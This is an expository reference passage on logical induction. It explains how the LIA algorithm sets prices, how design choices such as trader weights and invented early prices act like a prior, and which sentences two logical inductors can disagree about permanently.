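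A continuous version of this trader buys 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. It still buys a full share at any price below 40 cents and sells a full share at any price above 60, but at exactly 50 cents it does nothing. In general, if a continuous trader buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. This restriction limits traders only slightly. The essay *Market Logic I* notes that continuous traders can approximate a rule such as "buy below 3 cents, sell above" but can never follow it perfectly. Near 3 cents, their trades must change gradually from buying to selling.

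### How LIA sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by constructing one, called LIA. LIA merges all efficiently computable traders into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

LIA needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so LIA limits how long each program can run. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program in the kth pair for as many steps as that pair's polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, trader k uses it, and otherwise trader k does nothing that day. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others. Trader k starts trading on day k, so LIA has to consider only n traders on day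 n.

Three subroutines do the rest.

Budgeter caps a trader's losses at b dollars. Some traders lose money forever, and without a cap their losses could cancel out the gains of better traders. Each day, Budgeter checks whether the trader's order would lose more than what remains of the b dollars in any plausible world. If it would, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until it doesn't. Suppose b is 5, the trader is already down 3 dollars in some world, and its next order would lose another 4 dollars there. Only 2 dollars are left, so Budgeter halves the order. Once the trader's original orders would have lost b dollars or more in a plausible world, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading. If a trader's losses never reach b, Budgeter doesn't change its orders. Losses count even if no proof ever confirms them. For example, a trader that buys a share of the same independent sentence every day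 at 50 cents will use up any budget, because worlds in which the sentence is false remain plausible.

TradingFirm adds up the traders. On day n its order is

Σ<sub>k ≤ n</sub> Σ<sub>b ≥ 1</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> × (trader k's order with budget b).

Each trader appears with every whole-number budget, since nobody can know in advance how much a good trader will need. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day, all those above some computable size leave the trader's order unchanged, so LIA can treat them together. Trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so TradingFirm can lose at most Σ 2<sup>−k−b</sup> × b = 2 dollars.

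MarketMaker sets the prices after receiving TradingFirm's strategy for the day, which gives the firm's order for any prices the market might choose. One can define a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because strategies are. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has at least one fixed point, which the map leaves unchanged. Here, each point in the cube is a possible set of prices for the finitely many sentences in the order. At a fixed point, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 dollar and sells one only if its price is already 0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

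The fixed point may involve irrational prices, so MarketMaker approximates it. It goes through a list of all finite tables of rational prices and stops at the first one at which the day's order gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. It can check every world because the gain depends only on the truth values of the sentences in the order, which have finitely many combinations. This margin limits only the day's total gain, so a price of 66 cents is acceptable if the firm buys little enough at that price. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, instead describes the margin as a limit on individual prices, so that whatever the firm buys costs almost a dollar and whatever it sells sells for almost nothing.

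The proof that LIA is a logical inductor combines these bounds:

1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. It is trader k for some k.
2. Starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market.
3. Its losses are bounded, so some budget b is large enough never to restrict it. With that budget it also exploits the market.
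4. When this version is ahead by G dollars, TradingFirm is ahead by at least 2<sup>−k−b</sup> × G − 2, because everything else in the firm can lose at most 2 dollars. As G has no upper bound, TradingFirm exploits the market too.
5. But MarketMaker lets TradingFirm gain at most 1/2 dollar on day 1, 1/4 on day 2 and so on, which adds up to less than 1 dollar in any world. So no such trader exists.

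A new theorem makes some worlds implausible. This changes how much money the traders have left, which changes the firm's order and therefore the price. Nothing in this procedure resembles Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that this way of updating is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether someone can find a more principled account of it.

### A price set by two traders

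A small case shows how the weights enter. Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence φ, and ignore budgets and entry dates. At price p, trader 1 demands 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 demands 0.2 − p shares. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which are the values of 2<sup>−k−b</sup> for k = 1 and k = 2 when b is 1. The combined order is

(1/4)(0.9 − p) + (1/8)(0.2 − p) = 0.25 − 0.375p.

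This is zero when p is 2/3 (about 0.67). At that price trader 1 buys 0.23 of a share and trader 2 sells 0.47, and the two orders cancel once weighted. MarketMaker's adjustment rule would raise a price of 0.50 to 0.56 and lower one of 0.80 to 0.75, and it leaves only 2/3 unchanged.

With the weights swapped, the combined order is 0.1625 − 0.375p, and the price is 0.43. The traders and the theorems are the same, but the reasoner now thinks φ is more likely false than true. In both cases the price is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2, and it depends only on the ratio of the weights.

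One can also think of the weights as starting capital. In *Market Logic I*, Alice has 70 cents to spend on shares of some good and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. Their trades balance at a price of 70 cents. If Alice had 30 cents and Bob had 70, the price would be 30 cents. In the essay, new traders arrive every day, each with less money than the last, just as LIA gives smaller weights to traders further down its list.

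LIA learns because traders' capital changes as they win and lose. Suppose that a new sentence comes up each day, both traders treat it as they treated φ, and by the next day it turns out to be a theorem. At a price of 0.67, trader 2 loses about 16 cents a day, so its budget of 1 dollar covers six full orders. On the seventh day Budgeter reduces its order, and from the eighth day only trader 1 trades and the price is 0.90. In the full algorithm, versions of trader 2 with larger budgets and smaller weights would keep trading for longer, so the price would rise in stages.

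### Where the prior enters

LIA has no table of initial probabilities. Any sentence that no trader's order mentions has price 0, so a sentence and its negation can both have price 0. These zeros are blank entries and don't represent beliefs. But section 1's broad sense of "prior" also includes any part of a reasoner's design that fixes its early probabilities, and LIA has several design choices that do this.

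The order and weights of the traders have the most obvious effect. They depend on how one numbers programs and polynomials, much as Solomonoff's prior depends on the reference machine. Moving a trader from place 2 on the list to place 40 divides its weight by 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion, and delays its start until day 40. A trader with less weight takes longer to correct the market. As with programs on a universal computer, the same trader appears on the list infinitely often, once for each pairing of a program that produces its strategies with a polynomial that gives that program enough time. The trader's influence depends on the total weight of all its copies.

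The proof works with any positive weights, not just 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, as long as the sum of weight times budget is finite and the firm's orders remain computable. A designer can therefore put a favourite trader first and give it almost all the weight. The size of a trader's orders also affects the price. If trader 2 in the example demanded 100 times as many shares, the price would fall from 0.67 to 0.21, at least until the trader's budget ran out.

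The search for prices also leaves room for choice, because MarketMaker accepts the first price table on its list that keeps the traders' possible gain within the day's margin. In the two-trader example, the combined order can gain at most 25 cents at any price. The margin is 50 cents on day 1 and 25 cents on day 2, so every price from 0 to 1 is acceptable on those days, and LIA's choice depends only on the search sequence. On day 5 the margin is about 3 cents, and any price from 0.50 to 0.77 is acceptable. By day 10 the range has shrunk to roughly 0.66 to 0.67. The range need not shrink so quickly for a sentence that only traders far down the list of traders trade. All the copies of trader k with different budgets have a combined weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>, which is also the margin on day k. If trader k orders at most one share and nobody else trades that sentence, its order cannot force any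 particular price on the day it arrives.

Someone who has settled on a theory still has to choose a deductive process. One process might release the theorems of PA in order of proof length, while another might prioritise theorems about prime numbers. Both eventually release the same theorems, but on a given day they leave different worlds plausible. Budgeter then restricts different traders, and the prices can differ. The criterion is also defined relative to a particular deductive process.

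Finally, anyone can choose the prices of the first days by hand. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices to 0 on day 23. For price tables like LIA's, in which only finitely many sentences have a price above 0, one can turn any trader that exploits the altered market into one that exploits the original by writing the altered prices into its program as constants. The new trader places the same orders on all the unaltered days, and the altered days change its net worth by at most a fixed amount.

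So a designer who wants a conventional prior could, for instance, fill in the first million days with approximations to Eisenstat's probabilities. If they overwrite only the prices LIA reports and leave its calculations alone, LIA's own prices return on the next day. They could also feed the invented prices to LIA as its history. TradingFirm then makes at most some fixed amount on the invented days and at most 2<sup>−n</sup> on each later day n, so the proof still works. The invented prices can then have lasting effects, because traders respond to past prices and Budgeter tracks past gains and losses.

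### One criterion, many markets

Once these choices are made, LIA is deterministic and produces exactly one market, but many markets satisfy the criterion. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an online commentary on the 2016 paper, says that other implementations probably exist and that the properties proved in the paper will hold for all of them. The result about altered days shows that others do exist, because changing a single price on a single day turns one logical inductor into another.

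All logical inductors share the assumptions built into the criterion, including polynomial time and classical logic. A world counts as plausible only if it obeys Boolean logic, which is why prices come to resemble classical probabilities. *Market Logic I* concludes that the framework gives no independent reason to favour classical logic or classical probability, since it assumes classical logic from the start. According to the essay, Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1.

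Within the class, any theorem that follows from the criterion alone holds whatever the order of traders, the weights or the invented history. But the price of a particular sentence on a particular day can depend on all three.

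## On which sentences can logical inductors disagree for ever?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for any fixed sentence converges, and that the limiting probabilities are coherent. Two logical inductors over the same theory therefore converge to the same probability for every decidable sentence, whatever their traders' weights or early probabilities. For a single independent sentence, coherence allows any probability from 0 to 1. The logical induction criterion rules out 0 and 1 but almost nothing in between, so the starting point can permanently affect the sentence's probability.

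### Why limiting probabilities stay off 0 and 1

By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting probability of φ is above 0 if Γ does not refute φ, and below 1 if Γ does not prove φ.

The proof of the first half uses a trader that starts with 1 dollar and buys φ as its price falls. When the price drops below 50 cents, the trader spends 50 cents and gets at least one share. Below 25 cents, it spends another 25 cents, and so on, each time spending half of what it has left. It can never lose more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares. Because Γ never refutes φ, every day there is some plausible world where φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would then be unbounded, so it would exploit the market. A second trader, which sells φ when it is expensive, keeps the limit below 1 in the same way.

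If Γ does refute φ, no plausible world makes φ true after the refutation. The first trader's shares are then worthless and it has lost at most a dollar, so the price can go to 0 without the trader exploiting the market.

These theorems constrain only the limit. On any particular day, a logical inductor can still give probability 0 or 1 to something that logic has not settled, which breaks what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule. A Bayesian can never recover from such a mistake by conditioning, but a logical inductor, which does not update by Bayes' rule, can recover.

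When a theory has infinitely many axioms, a reasoner can give each axiom positive probability and still give the whole theory probability 0. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation of mathematics, is such a theory. A reasoner who starts from pure logic and gives each axiom of ZFC probability 1/2, independently of the others, gives the first ten together a probability of about one in a thousand, and all of them together a probability of 0. A stronger guarantee, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. For any sequence of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … that a program can list and that is consistent with Γ, there is an ε > 0 such that every φ<sub>n</sub> has a limiting probability of at least ε. If φ<sub>n</sub> is the claim that the first n axioms of ZFC are all true, then ZFC as a whole gets positive probability, provided it is consistent.

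The Bayesian reasoner with a computable prior gave probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives this a positive probability. It can do so because no program can calculate its limiting probabilities, although the market is computable.

### How the bounds depend on the inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues also bound how close to 0 and 1 the limits can come. Let κ(φ) be the complexity of φ, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print it. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that every independent sentence φ satisfies

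C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup> ≤ P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>,

where P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is the limiting probability. They call these the Occam bounds, because simpler sentences get more protection. The lower bound for a 20-bit sentence is about a billion times as high as the one for a 50-bit sentence.

But C depends on the inductor, and no single constant works for all of them.

LIA's accounts show roughly where C comes from. Suppose trader k has a budget of 1 dollar and spends all of it on φ if the price falls to ε. In worlds where φ is true, it gains 1/ε − 1 dollars. With this budget, the trader has weight 2<sup>−k−1</sup> in TradingFirm. TradingFirm gains less than 1 dollar in any world, and everything else in it can lose at most 2 dollars, so the trader gains less than 3 × 2<sup>k+1</sup> dollars. For trader 10, that is 6,144 dollars. If its threshold is 1/6,145, the price of an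 independent sentence can never fall that low once the trader is active. In place 40, the same trader could guarantee only that the price stays above about 1 in 6.6 trillion.

The proofs of these bounds include a trader's gains in worlds that no proof will ever confirm. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that this may make the criterion too strong. Suppose a reasoner quoted its limiting probabilities every day from the start. Take a family of unprovable sentences arranged in levels, with 2<sup>m</sup> sentences at level m, exactly one of which is true. For example, the sentences at level m could be all the possible claims about the first m bits of an unknown sequence. The prices at each level sum to 1 dollar, so some sentence at level m costs at most 2<sup>−m</sup> dollars.

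A trader can buy 1 dollar's worth of each of these sentences in turn, selling its holding each day before buying the next. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that dollar. Its possible gain at level m is at least 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 dollars, which grows without bound. A market with prices fixed at their limiting values therefore fails the test, even though the market that converges to those prices passes it.

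This trader gets rich only in worlds that no program can describe, since uniform non-dogmatism would otherwise keep the prices up. The essay suggests ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with measure 0. It also considers requiring the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity instead of spiking now and then, but a commenter sketches an argument that a frozen distribution would fail that test too. Either change would weaken the criterion, so every present logical inductor would still pass, and the room for disagreement over independent sentences could grow but not shrink.

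### Two inductors built to disagree

How far apart can two limits be? The following argument is this reference's own, but it uses only the definitions of Garrabrant and colleagues.

Suppose the language also contains infinitely many atoms b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, …, which might stand for the results of coin tosses. An atom has no inner structure, and it combines with other sentences only through "and", "or" and "not". These atoms never appear in the sentences that the deductive process outputs. Let P be any logical inductor over this process.

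1. The first ten atoms can be true or false in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns. Exactly one pattern holds in each world, so the limiting probabilities of the patterns add up to 1. At least one pattern, s, therefore has a limiting probability of at most 1/1,024.
2. Translate every sentence by replacing b<sub>1</sub> with "pattern s holds" and each later atom b<sub>j</sub> with b<sub>j+9</sub>. So b<sub>2</sub> becomes b<sub>11</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> becomes b<sub>12</sub>, and so on. Leave everything else unchanged.
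3. Let Q be the market that prices each sentence as P prices its translation.
4. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits Q. A second trader can place the same orders on P, but for the translated sentences. Translating takes little time, so this trader is efficiently computable too.
5. The two traders have the same possible net worths. For any plausible world in which the first trader has a certain net worth, there is a matching world for the second. It has pattern s if b<sub>1</sub> is true in the original world and some other pattern if b<sub>1</sub> is false, and its remaining atoms move up nine places. The matching world is also plausible, because the theorems released so far do not mention the atoms. The same correspondence works in reverse.
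6. The second trader would therefore exploit P, which is impossible. So Q is a logical inductor as well.

Q's limiting probability for b<sub>1</sub> is P's limiting probability for pattern s, which is under 0.1%. If step 2 instead replaces b<sub>1</sub> with "pattern s does not hold", the result is a logical inductor whose limiting probability for b<sub>1</sub> is over 99.9%. The two new inductors disagree this much even though they have the same theory and receive the same theorems on the same days.

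With 20 atoms instead of ten, the probability of b<sub>1</sub> falls below one in a million, and adding more atoms can make it arbitrarily small. The complexity of b<sub>1</sub> stays the same, so no single C works for every logical inductor.

The argument doesn't identify s. It shows only that at least one of 1,024 explicitly described markets gives b<sub>1</sub> such a low probability.

### Choosing the limit in advance

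Relabelling works for atoms that the theorems leave completely free, but proofs tie arithmetical sentences to one another. *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*, which MIRI (2016) listed among its new research, covers these sentences too. For any coherent distribution over the completions of a theory, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error above 0, some logical inductor over the theory has limiting probabilities within that margin of the distribution's for every sentence on the list. In topological terms, the limits are dense under weak convergence.

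The proof adds to LIA one rich trader that serves only to push prices towards the chosen values. For example, if the target for a single independent sentence φ is 0.7, the trader orders 0.7 − p shares of φ at price p, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above.

1. Score the trader by adding 0.7 times its net worth if φ is true to 0.3 times its net worth if φ is false. On this score a share of φ is worth 70 cents, so each day's order adds (0.7 − p)<sup>2</sup> dollars. The score never falls.
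2. MarketMaker keeps the combined gain of all traders below 1 dollar in any world, and the original traders can lose at most 2 dollars between them. The extra trader's net worth therefore stays below 3 dollars, whether φ is true or false.
3. Because the score is never negative, a limit on gains in one case also limits losses in the other. The extra trader can never be down by more than 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7 dollars. The traders' total losses remain bounded, so the proof that LIA is a logical inductor still works.
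4. The score also stays below 3 dollars. The daily amounts (0.7 − p)<sup>2</sup> therefore add up to less than 3, which is possible only if p converges to 0.7.

The price is 10 cents or more away from the target on fewer than 300 days. The designer doesn't need to know that φ is independent, because Budgeter can cap the extra trader's losses at 8 dollars. The cap never takes effect if φ is independent. If φ turns out to be decidable, the trader eventually runs out of money and the price goes to 1 or 0 as usual.

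Nothing about φ makes 0.7 the right probability, and the same construction works for 0.01 or 0.99. The extra trader uses no evidence and never updates. It prevails because its bets can't be proved wrong and the designer gave it enough money to outlast traders that bet differently.

The designer's freedom is limited because the density result covers only finitely many sentences at a time. It fails if the inductor has to match the chosen distribution on all events at once, including those that involve infinitely many sentences. For example, a distribution can give probability 1 to a completion of the theory so complex that no program can approach it, even by revising its guesses indefinitely. Every logical inductor gives that completion probability 0 in the limit, because if the probability were positive, one could reconstruct the completion from the inductor's limiting probabilities, which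 a program can approach. There are also uncountably many coherent distributions but only countably many programs, and so only countably many logical inductors. The limits of logical inductors therefore come close to every coherent distribution but leave most of them out, much as the rational numbers do with the real numbers.

### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA is consistent" is true, but PA cannot prove it. Every logical inductor over PA therefore gives it a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. The construction with the extra trader produces some inductors for which this probability is 0.001 and others for which it is 0.999.

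These inductors still agree about every search for a contradiction that anyone could complete. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. So even an inductor whose probability that PA is consistent converges to 0.001 eventually assigns a high probability to there being no contradiction among all proofs of up to f(n) symbols.

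It can combine these opinions because PA has completions that contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. In some of these completions, PA has a proof of a contradiction with a non-standard length. No theorem of PA excludes such completions, and neither does checking more ordinary numbers. Excluding them would require a further condition linking the probability of a universal claim to the probabilities of its instances. Gaifman proposed one, but the logical induction criterion does not include it.

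An inductor's doubt about the consistency of PA can affect what it expects of its own prices. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) adds a clause to LIA that sets all prices to 0 for ever if the deductive process releases a contradiction, which never happens if PA is consistent. PA can then prove that the limiting price of a trivially true sentence is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The actual price converges to 1, but the inductor's expected value for that limit converges to the limiting probability it gives to PA's consistency. If that probability is 0.3, the inductor will eventually price the sentence near 1 while expecting its limiting price to be about 0.3. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor over PA avoids this mismatch.

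### Decidable sentences on the day they come up

Two logical inductors can disagree for ever about each day's new sentence, even when every sentence in the sequence is decidable. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example over PA. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be true exactly if the first inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. The first inductor's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n then converges to 50 cents, while the second inductor's price approaches 1 dollar when φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem and 0 when it is not. One way to build the second inductor is to make it resist slower traders too, including those with enough time to calculate the first inductor's prices.

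The gap on the newest sentence therefore stays near 50 cents. The second inductor has an advantage because the sentences are about the first inductor's prices.

Averaging the two markets does not settle such disagreements, because the average is not a logical inductor. Its price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is close to 75 cents when φ<sub>n</sub> is true and close to 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy when the price is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25 cents, making about 25 cents on each sentence once it is settled. The example does not show whether averages of limiting probabilities are always the limits of some logical inductor, a question raised by a commenter.

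### When a lasting disagreement is a mistake

Whether permanent disagreement is a defect depends partly on whether the disputed sentence is definitely true or false. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes this hypothesis. Some philosophers and mathematicians think the concept of a set is too indefinite to settle it, so that it is true in some legitimate universes of sets and false in others. On this view, two inductors over ZFC that assign it probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 need not be mistaken. Others think the hypothesis is simply true or false. If they are right, one of the two inductors favours the wrong answer, and no proof from ZFC will correct it.

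It is much harder to deny that there is a fact about whether a program ever halts. If PA is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in PA will run for ever, but PA cannot prove that it will. If a program does halt, PA can prove it, so whenever "this program never halts" is independent of PA, it is true. The ideal probability for all these sentences is therefore 1, but every logical inductor converges to a lower one. Depending on its design, an inductor might converge to 0.999, which is nearly right, or to 0.001, which is badly wrong, and more computation will not remove the difference.

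However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to such a program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0. Both inductors will therefore eventually assign a low probability to the program halting by any deadline they can compute, while a bet that it halts at some time will never be settled. The error concerns a real fact, but it does not affect forecasts of anything that a finite run could check.

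Some of this uncertainty is also useful. A reasoner that gave probability 0 to "PA is inconsistent" could not sensibly condition on it to explore what follows, even though PA can't refute it. Non-dogmatism keeps every consistent extension of the theory available.

### What new axioms do

Adopting a new axiom is the most direct way to end a disagreement. For a logical inductor P and a sentence ψ consistent with Γ, the conditional price of φ on day n is P<sub>n</sub>(φ and ψ) / P<sub>n</sub>(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs only 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. The same holds for an infinite sequence of new axioms, added one each day, if an efficient program can generate the sequence.

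Suppose two inductors over PA have limiting probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 for the sentence "PA is consistent", and we add that sentence to the axioms of both. Both now give it probability 1 in the limit, and they agree in the limit on every sentence the stronger theory proves or disproves. But the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency, so they may disagree about that. By Gödel's theorem, the same is true whatever axioms we add to PA, as long as the resulting theory is consistent and a program can generate its axioms.

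A new axiom can even create disagreement. Let x and ψ be two sentences, with all four combinations of true and false consistent with the theory. By the density result, there are inductors whose limits come as close as one likes to these values:

| Combination | First inductor | Second inductor |
|---|---|---|
| x true, ψ true | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| x true, ψ false | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| x false, ψ true | 0.05 | 0.45 |
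| x false, ψ false | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Both inductors give x a probability of about 0.5. If both adopt ψ, the first raises its probability for x to about 0.9 and the second lowers its probability to about 0.1. They had assigned the same probabilities to x and ψ separately, but had always disagreed about how the two were connected.

Conditioning also lets a reasoner start with no axioms. In *Universal Inductors*, Scott Garrabrant describes a reasoner, called a universal inductor, that has a computable probability distribution over infinite bit strings on each day. Each bit stands for an atom, and the deductive process is empty, so the reasoner never receives any theorems. Its probabilities obey Boolean logic every day, not just in the limit. Matching the bits with sentences of arithmetic and conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems of PA released so far gives a logical inductor over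 PA. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the theorems of ZFC instead gives a logical inductor over ZFC. This is closer to a conventional prior, since the reasoner has a distribution before it sees any theorem. But the distribution keeps changing from day to day even without new evidence, and different universal inductors converge to different limits.

### What new data do

Logical inductors can also learn facts about the world by conditioning on atoms. Let σ be a finite string of n bits, and let P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) be the limiting probability that the first n atoms match it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0, which again depends on the inductor,

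P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) > C × M(σ) for every string σ,

where M is Solomonoff's universal prior, also known as the universal semimeasure. If a k-bit program prints an infinite sequence, all its initial segments therefore have limiting probabilities above C × 2<sup>−k</sup>. By the mistake bound for Bayesian updating, a reasoner who starts from P<sub>∞</sub> and conditions on the bits one at a time gives probability 1/2 or less to at most k + log<sub>2</sub>(1/C) of them. If C is 2<sup>−30</sup> and the program is 20 bits long, that is at most 50 bits.

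This applies to the two inductors with opposite opinions about b<sub>1</sub>. Once they observe b<sub>1</sub> and the atoms after it, both limiting distributions will learn to predict any computable sequence, and the gap between their probabilities for the next bit will shrink to zero. Their disagreement about b<sub>1</sub> is permanent only if they never observe whether it is true.

The reverse inequality fails. For any positive constant C, however small, some string σ has P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) greater than M(σ)/C. The limit of a logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all completions of PA, whereas M gives that set probability 0. This is a further problem for the retracted proposal to update the universal prior on theorems, because as one conditions on more axioms, their joint probability tends to 0 and the conditional probabilities may be badly behaved.

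It is less clear how much agreement to expect on sequences that no program can print. *Universal Inductors* asks whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other, meaning that each gives every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. If they do, they give probability 0 to the same events. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, two reasoners who start from them and see the same data can then be certain that their opinions will merge. If some pair of limits do not dominate each other, there is no such general guarantee, even though both reasoners would learn every computable pattern.

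## How long does the starting point keep its influence?

Any two logical inductors over PA agree in the limit about every theorem, but they may take arbitrarily long to get there. Changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so for any given day, some logical inductor assigns "1+1=2" probability 0 until then. The criterion by itself therefore implies nothing about the prices on any particular day. For an inductor with a fixed design, it may still be possible to calculate in advance an upper bound on how long it will take.

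### No computable deadline

Such a deadline would be a function f such that the price of any theorem φ stays above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). Every inductor has such a function, because the price of each theorem converges to 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute one for any logical inductor over a theory that, like PA, can represent computable functions. Their proof shows how such a program could be used to test whether a sentence is provable.

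1. Suppose a program computes f. Take any sentence φ and run two searches in parallel, one through proofs and one through prices.
2. The proof search looks for a proof of φ. If it finds one, answer "provable".
3. The price search looks for whole numbers b and n such that day n comes after f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/b or less. If it finds them, φ has missed a deadline that every theorem meets, so answer "not provable".
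4. If φ is a theorem, the proof search succeeds and the price search cannot.
5. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting probability below 1. For some b, the price is then below 1 − 1/b on all sufficiently late days, so the price search succeeds.
6. The procedure always halts with the right answer. No program can decide provability in such a theory, so no program computes f.

Waiting for proofs alone can cause delays that no computable function bounds. If a computable function bounded the length of each theorem's shortest proof, a program could decide provability by checking every proof up to that length, but provability is undecidable. A logical inductor often anticipates proofs, but not well enough to meet a computable deadline for every theorem.

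The same is true of any computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent over PA in the limit. If a program could calculate when each probability would settle to within a given margin of its limit, it could run the procedure until then and read off the limit to that accuracy. The limit would be both computable and coherent, which Mercier and colleagues showed to be impossible.

It is hard to tell a temporary effect of the starting point from a permanent one. Suppose two inductors price φ at 0.2 and 0.8 after a million days. A proof might end the disagreement tomorrow, or φ might be independent and the disagreement might last forever. Neither inductor has a computable deadline after which an observer could rule out a proof.

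### When "timely" learning begins

Some of the strongest theorems about logical inductors concern a new sentence each day. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, …, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning the sequence "in a timely manner". This means that for every ε > 0, there is some day N after which the price of the day's sentence is always within ε of the right value. They point out that this definition puts no limit on N.

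Waiting for proofs can hold up the learning, as with the slow program from section 1, whose nth sentence takes 10<sup>n−1</sup> days to prove. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof sketch buys a share in the day's sentence if it is too cheap, waits until the deductive process has settled that sentence, and then buys another. If it buys a share in the tenth sentence on day 10, it has to wait until day 1,000,000,000. The next sentence it buys is roughly the billionth, and proving that sentence takes a number of days with about a billion digits.

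Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make the proof easy, and note that a cleverer one could exploit low prices faster. But no trader can collect on a sentence before its proof arrives, and by day 1,000,000 the process has settled only seven of these sentences.

### Starting wealth as a prior

The delay also depends on how much weight the relevant traders start with. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their reading of prices as probabilities to that of Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, who study a simpler market where one can calculate the effect exactly. Trader i gives the next event probability p<sub>i</sub> and starts with a share w<sub>i</sub> of all the money. It stakes whatever fraction of its money maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. The traders' orders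 then balance at the price

p = Σ w<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>,

and if the event happens, trader i's share of the money becomes w<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> / p. This is Bayes' rule, with w<sub>i</sub> as the prior probability that trader i is right.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also bound how much a bad starting distribution can worsen the market's predictions. They measure the market and each trader by log loss, which is ln(1/q) each time something happens that was given probability q. The market's total loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>), even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Like the mistake bound for Bayesian updating, this bound depends on the prior only through its logarithm.

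With a budget of 1 dollar, the first trader on LIA's list has weight 2<sup>−2</sup> and the 59th has weight 2<sup>−60</sup>. Suppose only one trader has noticed that every sentence in some sequence is true, and all the other money is bet at even odds. While the price is near 50 cents, each settled bet doubles the informed trader's money. It needs two doublings to reach 1 if it is the first trader on the list, and 60 if it is the 59th.

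In the Kelly market the doublings slow down as the price rises, but the ratio of the informed trader's money to everyone else's doubles exactly each time. The price of the next sentence is then:

| Bets settled so far | Informed trader starts at 2<sup>−2</sup> | Informed trader starts at 2<sup>−60</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 55 | 1.000 | 0.515 |
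| 60 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 65 | 1.000 | 0.985 |

With the low starting weight, the price hardly moves for more than 50 bets, then rises almost to 1 within about ten more bets. Someone who watched only the first 50 bets might conclude that this market would never learn the pattern.

The time the extra 58 doublings take depends on how quickly bets settle. If one bet settles every day, the doublings take about two months. If bets settle on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, as they might for the slow program, a trader that starts at 2<sup>−2</sup> has doubled its money twice by day 100, while one that starts at 2<sup>−60</sup> doesn't reach the same amount until day 10<sup>60</sup>. For comparison, the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

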